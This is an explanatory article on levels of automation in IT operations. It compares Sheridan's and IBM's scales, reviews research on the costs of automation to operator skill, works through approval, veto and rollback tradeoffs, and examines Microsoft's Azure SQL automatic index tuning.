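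Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the group ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment, then ranked the results, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. With ties, the formula is τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q). C is the number of pairs in the same order on both rankings, and D is the number in opposite order. P is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and Q is the number not tied on results.

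For example, suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and the highest gives better performance than the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs have the same order for automation and performance, and the third is tied on performance, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. The group averaged τ across the experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of the single experiments as automation rises |
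|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no difference, 1 better |
| Workload reported by volunteers | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |

The group named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the costs are less certain, since only about half of the experiments that looked for them found them. The reduction in workload is uncertain too, because its average just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Ranking also discards the size of each effect. Losses of two seconds and two minutes count the same if both are significant, while a large loss in a small experiment may count as no difference.

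The most important result for the step from advice to action comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The group's explanation is that people lose their working understanding of the situation when the computer starts choosing actions for them.

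The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance by hand after a breakdown. Two experiments can suggest where the boundary lies but can't establish it. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's finding that situation awareness rose when the computer made the choice.

If the boundary is real, it falls lower than many people would expect, before the software acts on anything. A program that recommends a remedy already does some of the choosing, even if an operator approves every recommendation. Approval would then protect the system against a bad action but do much less to maintain the operator's skills.

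The group found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without drawbacks, and it rejected the popular advice that a medium level is best. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event call this "no free lunch". They recommend supporting diagnosis instead of decisions and avoiding the highest level, which reduces the harm from failures but also the benefits. They also recommend displays that show what the automation is doing (transparency). The meta-analysis found no sign that better displays weakened the trade-off, but it had too few experiments to detect anything except a large effect.

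Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. Suppose software saves an operator 4 minutes on each of 500 faults a month, or 2,000 minutes. Once a month it breaks down, and an operator who is out of practice takes 90 minutes to restore service instead of 30. The company loses 60 minutes of staff time to save 2,000. But if an hour of downtime costs more than about 33 hours of staff time, the company loses money. A busy online shop could easily be in that position, while an internal archive probably isn't.

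The slides also distinguish trust, which is a feeling, from dependence, which is what people do. The two often correlate only weakly. People ignore software they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and they use software they distrust if they are overloaded or their manager insists. This matters for IBM's plan to wait until administrators felt comfortable with the software's advice, because a survey of their comfort would be a poor guide to how closely they check that advice.

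### Licensed crews in nuclear control rooms

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning, who works on Norway's Halden reactor research programme, doubted that the results apply to professionals in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the four experiments that used other volunteers and found little support for the trade-off. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and military personnel planning future drone missions showed none on the two measures available. In another drone experiment, military personnel with no expertise in the task did worse in routine work as automation rose.

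In the fourth experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a full simulator. With more automated advice, the pilots did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. This is the lumberjack pattern among professionals in a realistic setting, so there is some evidence for it from complex workplaces, although the overall record is mixed.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had data of their own, and reported the main experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system guided them through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. In each scenario a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and respond.

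Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload didn't change, and neither did the crews' handling of the stuck valve. The conference slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) report that the effect on situation awareness was large (an effect size of 0.30) but only just significant (p = 0.05). One measure did support the lumberjack effect. The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop varied significantly with the degree of automation, in the direction the model predicts.

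The slides describe two related experiments:

- In a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures at all.
- In a Norwegian simulator in 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had dropped out of the loop. They flagged 17 probable cases, against 127 in which operators had stayed in it. After experts had gone through the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

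### The defenders' reply

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professional crews but argued that the 2020 experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives wrong instructions, but in the simulator the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults and doesn't itself fail could well improve their response.

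They also disputed the measure of situation awareness, which had crews rate how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or shut, and knowing its actual position is what helps in an emergency. The ratings may partly have reflected general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators have at any level of automation.

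Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the researchers had not measured routine performance and so could not compare it with performance under failure. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had been too quick to discount the crews' ratings, the one result that favoured the model.

Most of these objections are fair. The one about the measure of situation awareness is the most damaging, because the rise in situation awareness was the main evidence against the model. The objection about the valve is less decisive. Operators often have to catch an equipment fault while software handles the routine steps, so this was useful to test. Another weakness of the scenarios is that each crew met a stuck valve several times, so it can hardly have surprised them after the first.

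The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the levels might predict performance in simple tasks. Wickens and colleagues concluded that how far the effect extends to real workplaces "remains an open issue for further research". On this evidence, the trade-off is likely to occur in people with little training in the task, but it is uncertain whether it occurs in experts.

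IT operators fall between the two. Like the nuclear crews, they are professionals who know their systems. But nuclear crews regularly rehearse failures in simulators, while many administrators meet a given failure for the first time when it happens. Administrators also tend to handle several jobs at once, whereas the crews in the simulator worked through one procedure together. The control room findings may therefore be too optimistic for a data centre.

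Later research on cars hasn't settled the matter either. The experiments that preceded Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, had conflicting results. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

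### Is more automation always less control?

Other critics accept that automation affects operators but object to measuring it on a single scale. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the ten levels lead designers to believe that more automation always means less human control. He proposes a chart with separate axes for automation and human control. A piano is high on control and low on automation, while an airbag is the reverse because nobody has time to approve its release. A surgical robot can be high on both, since the surgeon directs the cut and the machine makes it more precise than a hand could.

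Telford's comparison of autonomic computing with a camera made much the same point for IBM in 2004. Shneiderman's chart also marks dangerous extremes, and he places the Boeing 737 MAX at the extreme of excessive automation because its flight control software relied on one sensor and was not mentioned in the manual, and pilots had not been trained to override it. By his account, even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

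The four-stage model answers part of this objection. The surgeon makes the decisions and the robot carries them out, so automation is low for decisions and high for execution. Shneiderman replies that the stages refine the levels but still present full automation as the goal. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the scale, though Parasuraman and colleagues did tell designers to lower a level when it harmed the operator. Shneiderman's own chart is less precise than the scale it would replace. Two engineers could agree that a system gives the operator a limited time to veto an action and still disagree about whether it offers "high" human control.

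Shneiderman's two-axis chart is also of limited help when only one party can have the last word. If software is about to restart a database and the operator wants to wait, the chart doesn't make clear, as the ten levels do, whose decision prevails.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argue that dividing up the work is the wrong place to start, because people and machines depend on each other while they do it. Suppose software moves a company's data overnight while an administrator runs the backups. A scale can rate the data move at level 7, but the administrator still needs to be able to see how far it has got, predict when it will finish and pause it if a backup is running late. Two systems at level 7 can differ widely in how well they allow for this. Designers who follow this approach list what each party needs from the other at every step, then build the displays and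 controls to provide it.

Shneiderman cites this group's warnings about "myths of autonomy" with approval, but he rejects its idea of computers as teammates and prefers to treat them as tools. He also quotes the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule that robots in use always fall short of the autonomy their builders planned, which leaves people without good ways to coordinate with them. A builder who expects level 10 sees little reason to design a screen for the operator who will have to step in.

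### Whether anyone can assign a level

Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic difficulty in their 2018 slides. In a 1998 experiment, experts had classified six realistic plant scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm these levels from records of what the automatic equipment had done. They subtracted the number of manual actions from the number taken by controllers, protection devices and automatic programs, then did the same with durations. None of the formulas reproduced the experts' levels, and by changing the formula they could give a scenario almost any level.

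They took this as a sign that levels may be an abstraction with little basis in real work. It seems safer to conclude that the failure counts more against grading a whole plant or data centre than against grading a single decision. A plant contains hundreds of automatic devices, each with its own level, and there is no obviously right way to average them. It is much easier to say whether one particular action needs approval.

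Some practitioners have dropped the levels for similar reasons. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber, a US aviation working group found that several airlines had written fixed levels into their policies for pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, so the combinations did not fit a single scale. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. A group of drilling engineers spent five or six meetings on the levels, and when its speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found them useful, nobody did. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, which Shneiderman quotes, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for a development roadmap, which is what IBM had designed its own levels to be.

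Kaber defended the levels as handy, proposed more detailed versions, and noted that the car industry had adopted a similar scale. He also argued that researchers should keep the levels until they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a poor predictor is still poor when there is no alternative, and that it can discourage the search for one. They are right about prediction, but the levels can also describe what software does. An operator can use that description to learn whether software will wait for approval, without a forecast of human performance.

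Researchers still use the levels to study newer software. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), argue that designers of AI decision aids often automate a person's reasoning when they mean only to support it. The decision-maker can then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis. It also suggests that an approval screen could simply ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the software's recommendation.

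## The operator's role on the two scales, level by level

IBM's five levels and Sheridan's ten both begin with people doing everything by hand, but the levels don't correspond exactly because IBM's scale rates a company and Sheridan's rates a single decision. Comparing them is still useful because IBM's levels describe the staff's job in detail, while Sheridan's show who makes the final decision about an action.

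IBM researchers connected the two traditions in 2004. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Barrett, Maglio and colleagues drew on field studies of database and web administrators at large service centres in the United States. They typically followed one administrator a day and collected nearly 200 hours of video. Among other things, they advise designers to introduce automation "gracefully as in Sheridan's degrees of automation". The software would first recommend changes, then carry them out by itself once administrators were comfortable applying them.

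Barrett and colleagues offered this as one possibility and didn't report testing it. Their proposal goes straight from advice to fully automatic execution, without giving the operator time to veto an action. They didn't match the other levels of the two scales.

### The two scales side by side

Ganek and Corbi don't use Sheridan's numbers to describe IBM's levels, so every placement in the table is an inference from their wording. The last column shows how firm each inference is.

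| IBM level | Sheridan level of a typical decision | Operator's role | How firm the placement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | 1 | Doer: finds the problem, chooses the remedy and applies it | Firm |
| 2. Managed | 1 | Analyst: interprets data that the software has gathered, then acts | Firm for the decision; the gathering of data is more automated |
| 3. Predictive | 2 to 5, most likely 4 or 5 | Approver: accepts or refuses what the software recommends | Firm that a person decides; unclear how many options the person sees |
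| 4. Adaptive | 6 to 9, most likely 7 | Supervisor of targets: checks results against SLAs | Firm that the software decides; unclear whether staff get a veto or a report |
| 5. Autonomic | 6 to 9 | Setter of goals: decides what the business wants from the system | Firm that it isn't 10; otherwise a guess |

The basic and managed levels share a Sheridan level because the software proposes nothing at either. Telford summarised the managed level as "centralized tools, manual actions". The analyst's work is still easier than the doer's. In one case that Barrett and colleagues observed, a misconfigured firewall stopped two servers from communicating. The administrators spent hours moving between the systems' separate management screens. The researchers thought a simple drawing of the whole configuration would have made the problem clear.

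Some automatic actions are much older than IBM's levels. According to Enterprise Management Associates, IBM used scripts in the 1970s to bypass failing mainframe components, and in the 1980s central consoles resolved common problems automatically. Those actions are at Sheridan's level 6 or above, even in a company that IBM would have graded as basic or managed. The table therefore shows only the typical decision at each IBM level.

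At IBM's predictive level, staff approve and start the actions. This is Sheridan's level 4 if the administrator types the commands and level 5 if the software carries them out once approved. The Health Center in IBM's DB2 database offered both, suggesting remedies and starting corrective action on request. A product that listed several remedies, which IBM's description allows, would be at level 2 or 3. IBM expected a "shorter approval cycle" at this level, but didn't say how approvers would get faster as recommendations multiplied.

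The adaptive level is the hardest to place on Sheridan's scale. In IBM's description, the system takes action and the staff manage performance against SLAs, which fits any of Sheridan's levels from 6 to 9. Sheridan's level 10 doesn't fit, because staff who manage performance against an SLA need some way to intervene when the system misses it. The best clue is Ganek and Corbi's example of the freezing application server, where the software reports its change afterwards, as at Sheridan's level 7. But they gave the example as a sign of where products were heading and didn't assign it to an IBM level.

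IBM's top level leaves people a larger role than Sheridan's. At Sheridan's level 10 the computer ignores people, whereas IBM's users still monitor the business and "alter the objectives". A single decision may look the same at IBM's levels 4 and 5, where the software might move some data to faster disks and log the move. The levels differ in where the target comes from. At the adaptive level, someone in the IT department has turned the business's wishes into an SLA, while at the autonomic level the software works from the business policy itself. IBM's step from level 4 to level 5 therefore has no counterpart on Sheridan's scale.

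Software can also advise operators on setting goals. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess wanted systems to check for goals that were inconsistent, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. In some cases, such as an overload, the system would explain the problem to an operator and offer alternatives. The choice of goal would then be at about Sheridan's level 3, while the same system moved data between disks at level 8. An operator who set goals this way would still make decisions with the software's help, but about different things and much less often.

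### What IBM's levels leave out

IBM's levels cover skills, procedures and performance measures, so they are more useful than Sheridan's to a manager who is planning training or rewriting job descriptions. Sheridan's levels are more useful to the administrator on duty, who needs to know whether the software will ask for approval, wait for an objection or act without asking.

How the software reports its actions matters because administrators don't watch for changes all day. Barrett and colleagues rarely saw anyone sit at a console and check the state of the systems. The administrators they observed mostly reacted to failures, and some had written their own programs to email or page them when something went wrong. For people who work like this, Sheridan's levels 7 and 8 are very different, because at level 8 they may first learn of a bad change from a customer's complaint.

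IBM's policy language had a similar gap. Telford's 2004 lecture gives each policy four parts:

- the scope, which says what the policy covers
- the precondition, which says when it applies
- the business value, which helps the system choose between competing aims
- the decision, which states the action or the desired result.

One of Telford's examples covers the transactions of "gold" customers between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and requires that 95 percent of reads take less than 10 milliseconds. None of the format's four parts is specifically for naming a person who must approve an action or be told about it. A company could write such a rule into the decision part, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

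IBM later separated some of these questions. UMBC ebiquity's *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004), the notice of a talk on IBM's management console, describes a version of the model with three dimensions. These are progress towards a closed loop, the scope of what is managed (from small components to whole business solutions), and the type of service work. A company could use this version to record that its loops were fully closed but covered only single components, which the five levels can't express.

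In *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!*, a 2005 position paper, Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues at the University of Victoria in Canada proposed that software could treat a lack of response to a notification as approval. If nobody answered a question, the software could treat that as permission to make the decision itself.

The second rule turns level 5 on Sheridan's scale into level 6. The administrator receives what looks like a request for approval, but the software will go ahead if no answer comes. An administrator who believes nothing happens without a reply could leave the message until morning and find the change already made. A request therefore needs to state what the software will do if nobody answers, and when.

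### What Sheridan's levels leave out

Sheridan's scale does not measure scope. Software that restarts servers and then reports it is at level 7 whether it restarts one test server or every payment server in the company. Barrett and colleagues expected the risk of unintended consequences to grow with scope, because one autonomic manager's changes can affect components that other managers control. A company that sets only a Sheridan level therefore leaves out much of what determines how much damage the software could do.

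The scale also takes the goal as given. Suppose a company tells its software to keep storage costs as low as possible but forgets to mention speed, and the software recommends moving the order records to slow, cheap disks. An approver who checks the recommendation only against the stated goal will accept it, so Sheridan's level 5 gives little protection unless the approver also questions the goal. Barrett and colleagues warned that high-level policies add a risk of misunderstandings between people and computers to the ordinary risk of mistyped commands.

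Sheridan's scale also does not account for how many recommendations there are. It describes the approval of a single recommendation, and that description stays the same when an administrator has hundreds to approve in a night, even though the work is different.

### Why approval stops scaling

Suppose software studies each day's traffic on a retailer's order database and recommends 40 settings changes every night, such as reserving more memory for a group of searches. An administrator needs three minutes to review each recommendation, so the night's work takes two hours. If the retailer expands and the software starts to produce 400 recommendations a night, reviewing them takes 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts.

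Suppose also that 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong. In a closed loop, the software would make all 400 changes without review, and on average eight would be wrong. A perfect reviewer would catch all eight, which works out to 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 hours of work for each.

At the old volume, reviewers also spent 2.5 hours for each error they caught, since 40 recommendations took two hours to review and contained an average of 0.8 errors. This figure is the review time per recommendation divided by the error rate (3 minutes ÷ 0.02 = 150 minutes). Approval therefore doesn't become less efficient as the volume grows, but the retailer runs out of people to do it.

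As the software makes fewer errors, operators spend more time approving changes for each error they catch. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, they spend five hours per error caught. That is worthwhile if a wrong change could stop orders for a day, but not if it would slow one report by a few seconds.

The retailer still has one administrator with two hours a night, enough to read 40 items properly. The table shows the average outcome at three of Sheridan's levels if the administrator picks 40 at random and judges them all correctly.

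| Sheridan level | What happens to the 360 unread items | Good changes made | Wrong changes left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Approval | They wait | 39 | 0 |
| 6. Veto window | They take effect | 392 | 7 |
| 7. Report afterwards | They have already taken effect | 392 | 7 |

Approval blocks every error but also keeps about 353 good changes a night from reaching the database. The averages for levels 6 and 7 hardly differ, because the administrator can veto only the changes they have time to read. The veto window at level 6 does prevent the few errors the administrator finds, which at level 7 do some harm before the administrator reverses them.

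The administrator could also try to read everything in two hours, but that leaves 18 seconds for each item, which is probably too little to judge a memory setting. Since 49 recommendations in 50 are right, an administrator who approved them all unread would seldom notice a problem, and every change would be recorded as authorised by a person.

Kaminski and colleagues argued that there is no point in delegating a complex task to a subordinate who asks for approval at every departure from the norm. They wanted the software to decide when to ask by weighing how closely the situation matched earlier ones, how urgent it was, how risky a mistake would be and how recently it had interrupted the people concerned. If the action could be undone and everyone had been interrupted lately, the software might act and send a low-priority message. If the action was irreversible and urgent, or if someone had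 just overruled the software, it might ask for advice by instant message.

In the retailer's case, suppose that 10 of the 400 recommendations would permanently delete old order records. The administrator can review those in half an hour. The other 390 can go through in a closed loop, with an average of 7.8 errors, all of them reversible. This uses the administrator's time much better than reviewing a random sample of 40, as long as the software can identify which actions are irreversible.

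Kaminski and colleagues also suggested a way for approvers to widen the software's scope gradually. An administrator who has approved a memory change for one database could extend the approval to every similar case, creating a new policy. The administrator could then restrict or cancel that policy from any later message about it. The researchers expected people to find it easier to generalise from a real case than to write rules from scratch. They had not yet tested this with users, and they admitted that the rules could become inconsistent and hard to manage.

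### What detection and rollback have to supply

A closed loop saves the retailer 20 hours of review but lets through about eight wrong changes a night. That is acceptable only if the software or staff can find and reverse those changes before they do much harm.

To find the wrong changes, the software has to measure the database's performance before and after each change. Suppose its check flags 90 percent of wrong changes and 5 percent of good ones. Out of 400 changes, it flags about 7 wrong ones and 20 good ones. Reviewing these 27 changes at three minutes each takes about 80 minutes, so the administrator has time to examine each one.

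The check still misses 0.8 wrong changes a night, or 24 in a month. Some will take time to show. Giving new orders more memory, for example, might speed up the shop immediately but slow down the accounts at the end of the month, long after the software has stopped monitoring the change. The retailer would need a second check that covers a full month and a record of changes that goes back at least that long.

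Finding which change caused a problem can also be difficult. If the software makes all 400 changes at once and orders slow down, any of them could be responsible. If it makes them one at a time and watches each for ten minutes, the job takes nearly 67 hours. Groups of 20 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but about a third of the groups would contain at least one wrong change (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Reversing those groups would undo around 125 good changes along with the eight wrong ones. The software could retry the good ones on later nights, so the main loss would be time.

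Rollback needs to be automatic, not just possible. Barrett and colleagues watched two administrators rehearse moving database tables on a test server. A script failed partway through because someone had accidentally deleted a semicolon, and the two needed over an hour to return the system to its starting point. If the retailer's staff spent an hour undoing each of eight wrong changes a day, rollback would take them eight hours a day. That is less than the 20 hours of review, but far more than one administrator's two hours a night.

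Undoing a change is especially hard after a command has reorganised a large amount of data. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted systems to warn administrators before they ran a command that couldn't be undone. The software could use the same information to determine which actions need approval. Even when a rollback is possible, it restores only the database. If a wrong setting made the shop reject orders for ten minutes, the customers may already have bought elsewhere.

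Testing on a copy of the database could catch some errors before they reach the live system. The administrators in the field study already worked this way, and might spend a week preparing a handful of commands for a short maintenance window. Software can run such tests much faster. But Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as real ones. They suggested running a new component alongside an established one that did a similar job.

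The average of eight errors a night may mislead because errors aren't always independent. One false assumption can make many recommendations wrong at once. After a big sale, for example, the software might tune the database for traffic that won't return. The retailer could average eight errors a night by having none for nine nights and 80 on the tenth.

In *Can self-managed systems be trusted?*, McCann, de Lemos and colleagues (2006) proposed safety margins to stop hard-to-predict systems from straying too far from what their builders intended. They also warned that the ways a system learned to detect faults might not suit a different environment, and wanted an expert to check them before other systems relied on them. If the retailer's software learned rules for spotting bad changes in its German shop, an expert should check those rules before the Japanese shop used them.

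For the order database, one margin could limit how much any setting may change in a night, and another could stop the software after too many flags. With the same detection rates as before, the check would raise about 20 flags on a night without errors and about 88 on a night with 80 errors. With a limit of 40, the software would finish its work on the night without errors, but on the night with 80 it would stop and call the administrator before it had made all its changes.

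That call would also take the administrator from supervising targets back to analyzing the system and perhaps acting on it, with a long list of recent changes to understand. Barrett and colleagues expected automation to reduce work in normal conditions and increase it in a crisis, so they wanted the software to let administrators quickly inspect any part of the system.

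## Database index tuning at Microsoft

Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, has a feature much like the retailer's imaginary tuning software. Since early 2016, it has been able to create and drop indexes by itself. Customers decide whether it only recommends these changes or also makes them, so the same software runs in an open loop on some databases and a closed loop on others.

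### Why choosing an index is risky

An index is a sorted copy of one or more columns of a table, with pointers to the full rows. If a shop's orders table has ten million rows, the database may have to read every row to find one customer's orders, unless the table has an index on the customer number, which lets the database find them in a few steps.

Indexes add work when data changes. The database has to add each new order to the table and to every index on it, so five indexes turn one write into six. Indexes also take up storage. There are many to choose from, since a table with ten columns allows 820 different indexes on one, two or three columns, counting each column order separately.

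*Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even skilled people rarely revise their indexes when the data or the application changes, because the work is so laborious. Microsoft gives the example of SnelStart, a software company with a separate database for each of its thousands of customers. Its staff couldn't tune every database, so they gave them all the same design, with indexes for every kind of use, and ended up with too many indexes.

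An index tuner is a program that tries to find the set of indexes, C, that minimises the total cost s₁·cost(Q₁, C) + … + sₙ·cost(Qₙ, C) within the available storage. Each Q is a query and each s is its weight. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) adds a condition that customers want, which is that no query should become much slower. For every query, cost(Q, C) ≤ (1 + λ) · cost(Q, C₀), where C₀ is the present set of indexes. If λ is 0.2, a query that now takes 100 milliseconds of processor time may take at most 120.

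The tuner can't build every candidate index to measure these costs, so it relies on estimates from the query optimiser, which chooses an execution plan (the sequence of steps) for each query. Ding and colleagues sampled pairs of plans in which the optimiser estimated a lower cost for the second. In about 20 to 30 percent of cases, the second plan's cost was higher. Some plans that the optimiser estimated at half to a tenth of the other plan's cost used at least twice as much processor time.

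Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, traced most of the serious slowdowns to the optimiser underestimating how many lookups a query would need. A database can combine two tables by taking each row from the first and looking up its matches in the second. A new index can lead the optimiser to choose this method by reducing the estimated time for each lookup. Suppose the optimiser estimates 100 rows at 0.1 milliseconds per lookup, or 10 milliseconds in total. If there are really a million rows, the lookups take 100 seconds, and reading the whole second table once would have been much faster.

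Wu and colleagues tested 724 queries from 14 workloads, ten of them real. With all the recommended indexes for each query in place, total running time fell by 47 percent, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 of the queries became significantly slower. A customer whose checkout page relied on one of those 46 could be worse off despite the overall gain.

### From recommendation to rollback

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes the service after more than two years of general availability. The service made recommendations for every database in Azure SQL Database, implemented them automatically for "a large fraction", and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

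Together with Microsoft's documentation of automatic tuning and Microsoft's *Find and apply performance recommendations*, their account gives this sequence:

1. Collect: the service monitors the queries on a database. It needs at least a day of activity for some recommendations, and it can more easily optimise for steady patterns than for irregular bursts.
2. Recommend: it proposes an index and rates the likely benefit as high, medium or low. It makes no proposal if the index would fill the database to more than 90 percent of its maximum size, or if the table is larger than 10 gigabytes.
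3. Choose: the customer applies the recommendation, discards it, or has already told the service to apply all such recommendations automatically.
4. Build: the service waits for a quiet period and builds the index while the database stays online. Once it has started, it doesn't pause or cancel the work, even if the load rises unexpectedly.
5. Validate: it compares performance before and after the change. This takes from 30 minutes to 72 hours, and longest for queries that seldom run.
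6. Keep or revert: the index stays if performance has improved. If performance gets worse, or doesn't improve significantly, the service removes the index.

According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), the service waits for a quiet period whenever the database is using more than 80 percent of its capacity, measured by combining processor, memory and disk use.

The service uses step 6 regularly. Wu and colleagues report that Microsoft had to revert around 11 percent of the indexes the service created because they made queries slower, although Microsoft's documentation calls such a result "unlikely". The figure dates from the service's early years, so the rate may have fallen since. It also covers only the slowdowns that the validation detected.

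### How a customer can lose the safety check

A customer who wants to approve each index can click the Apply button on Microsoft's website, which starts the same process of building, validating and, if necessary, reverting the index. The customer can instead copy the recommended command as a script and run it against the database. The service then doesn't monitor the index or remove it if it does harm, and Microsoft tells customers to check the results themselves.

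Administrators have good reason to prefer the script, because many companies keep every database change in a shared record, where a colleague reviews it before anyone runs it. Handling index recommendations this way adds a human review but loses the automatic check after the change. The automatic check is probably worth more, because the optimiser's estimates are often wrong. A reviewer can see that an index duplicates another or is on a table with heavy writes, but can't easily see that the optimiser has underestimated a row count by a factor of 10,000.

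The company can compensate by measuring the affected queries for a few days after each change. This measuring is the most laborious part of the job, and the service would otherwise do it for every index.

### What a reverted index looked like to its owners

The consultancy Virtual-DBA describes a case from July 2025. Automatic tuning added an index to a table in a reporting database and removed it about ten hours later. Its report showed that the whole workload had become 3.89 percent more expensive and the affected queries 108.15 percent more expensive. (Virtual-DBA places the database on Azure SQL Managed Instance, but Microsoft's documentation says that product doesn't support automatic index creation.)

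The report didn't identify the affected queries. The consultants first assumed that a reporting query had performed worse because the index was too large, and considered rebuilding it in compressed form. They then searched the database's history for commands that had used the table during those ten hours. The heaviest was a bulk insert, which loads many rows at once. It had run 712 times, and each time the database also had to update the new index. Compression would probably have made the loads even slower.

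Here the service caught an error that people could easily have missed. If nothing else in the workload changed, the affected queries had made up only about 3.6 percent of it (3.89 ÷ 108.15), and an administrator watching the total workload might have dismissed the small increase as normal variation. But the loads had already run slowly for up to ten hours, and rollback couldn't undo that delay.

In this case, the operator didn't have to choose or remove the index but still had to find out why it had failed. Virtual-DBA points out that one team often writes the reports while another loads the data, so neither may notice that an index that helps one is hurting the other. Its remedy was to drop such indexes before a heavy load and rebuild them afterwards, which requires knowing the loading schedule.

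Customers who want to know exactly when the service acts may have to keep their own records. The database consultant Brent Ozar, in *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?*, found the documentation "a little hand-wavy" on this point and set up a trigger that logged who changed which index, when and how.

### Which changes are automatic by default

Azure SQL Database has a third automatic option besides creating and dropping indexes. The optimiser sometimes switches a query to a new execution plan that turns out to be slower. The service can detect this and force the database to reuse the last plan that worked well.

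To tell a real slowdown from ordinary variation, Microsoft now uses Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages: t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). For the old plan (1) and the new plan (2), m is the average time, s is the spread of the times (standard deviation) and n is the number of runs. Suppose the old plan averaged 100 milliseconds over 30 runs with a spread of 20, and the new one averages 130 over 10 runs with a spread of 60. Then t is about 1.6, which could easily be chance. If the averages and spreads stay the same after 40 runs of the new plan, t is about 3 and the slowdown is very probably real. Microsoft repeats the test as more runs come in.

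The defaults for the three options have changed. Visual Studio Magazine's *AI-Based Automatic Tuning Is New Default for Azure SQL Database* (2017) reported that Microsoft would turn automatic tuning on by default from early 2018, and listed creating and dropping indexes among its functions. Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that, from March 2020, reverting to an earlier query plan would be on by default and creating and dropping indexes would be off. Servers that customers had already configured kept their settings.

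Microsoft's documentation still listed the 2020 defaults in May 2026. If the 2018 default included creating indexes, as the magazine's description suggests, Microsoft moved index creation from automatic back to advisory for customers who had never changed the setting. Some of the "large fraction" in the 2019 paper would then have been on automatic because of the default, not because an administrator had decided to trust the service.

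The 2020 notice says only that the new settings should give the best performance. A likely reason for the split is risk. Going back to an earlier plan changes one query, and that plan has already worked on that database. A new index takes time to build, uses storage and affects every write to the table.

Microsoft has not taken the same approach everywhere. In Microsoft Fabric, its data analytics platform, the SQL database creates indexes automatically by default.

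### Testing afterwards instead of approving beforehand

A customer who turns on automatic indexing gives up approving changes in advance in exchange for validation and rollback. This looks like a good trade for most indexes. An administrator reviewing 100 recommendations would have to find the 11 or so bad ones using much the same faulty estimates as the optimiser, whereas the service measures performance after the change. Automatic indexing also avoids the review work that makes approval impractical on thousands of databases.

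The trade works less well for queries that run rarely, because a slowdown may appear only after the 72 hours of validation, as with the retailer's month-end accounts.

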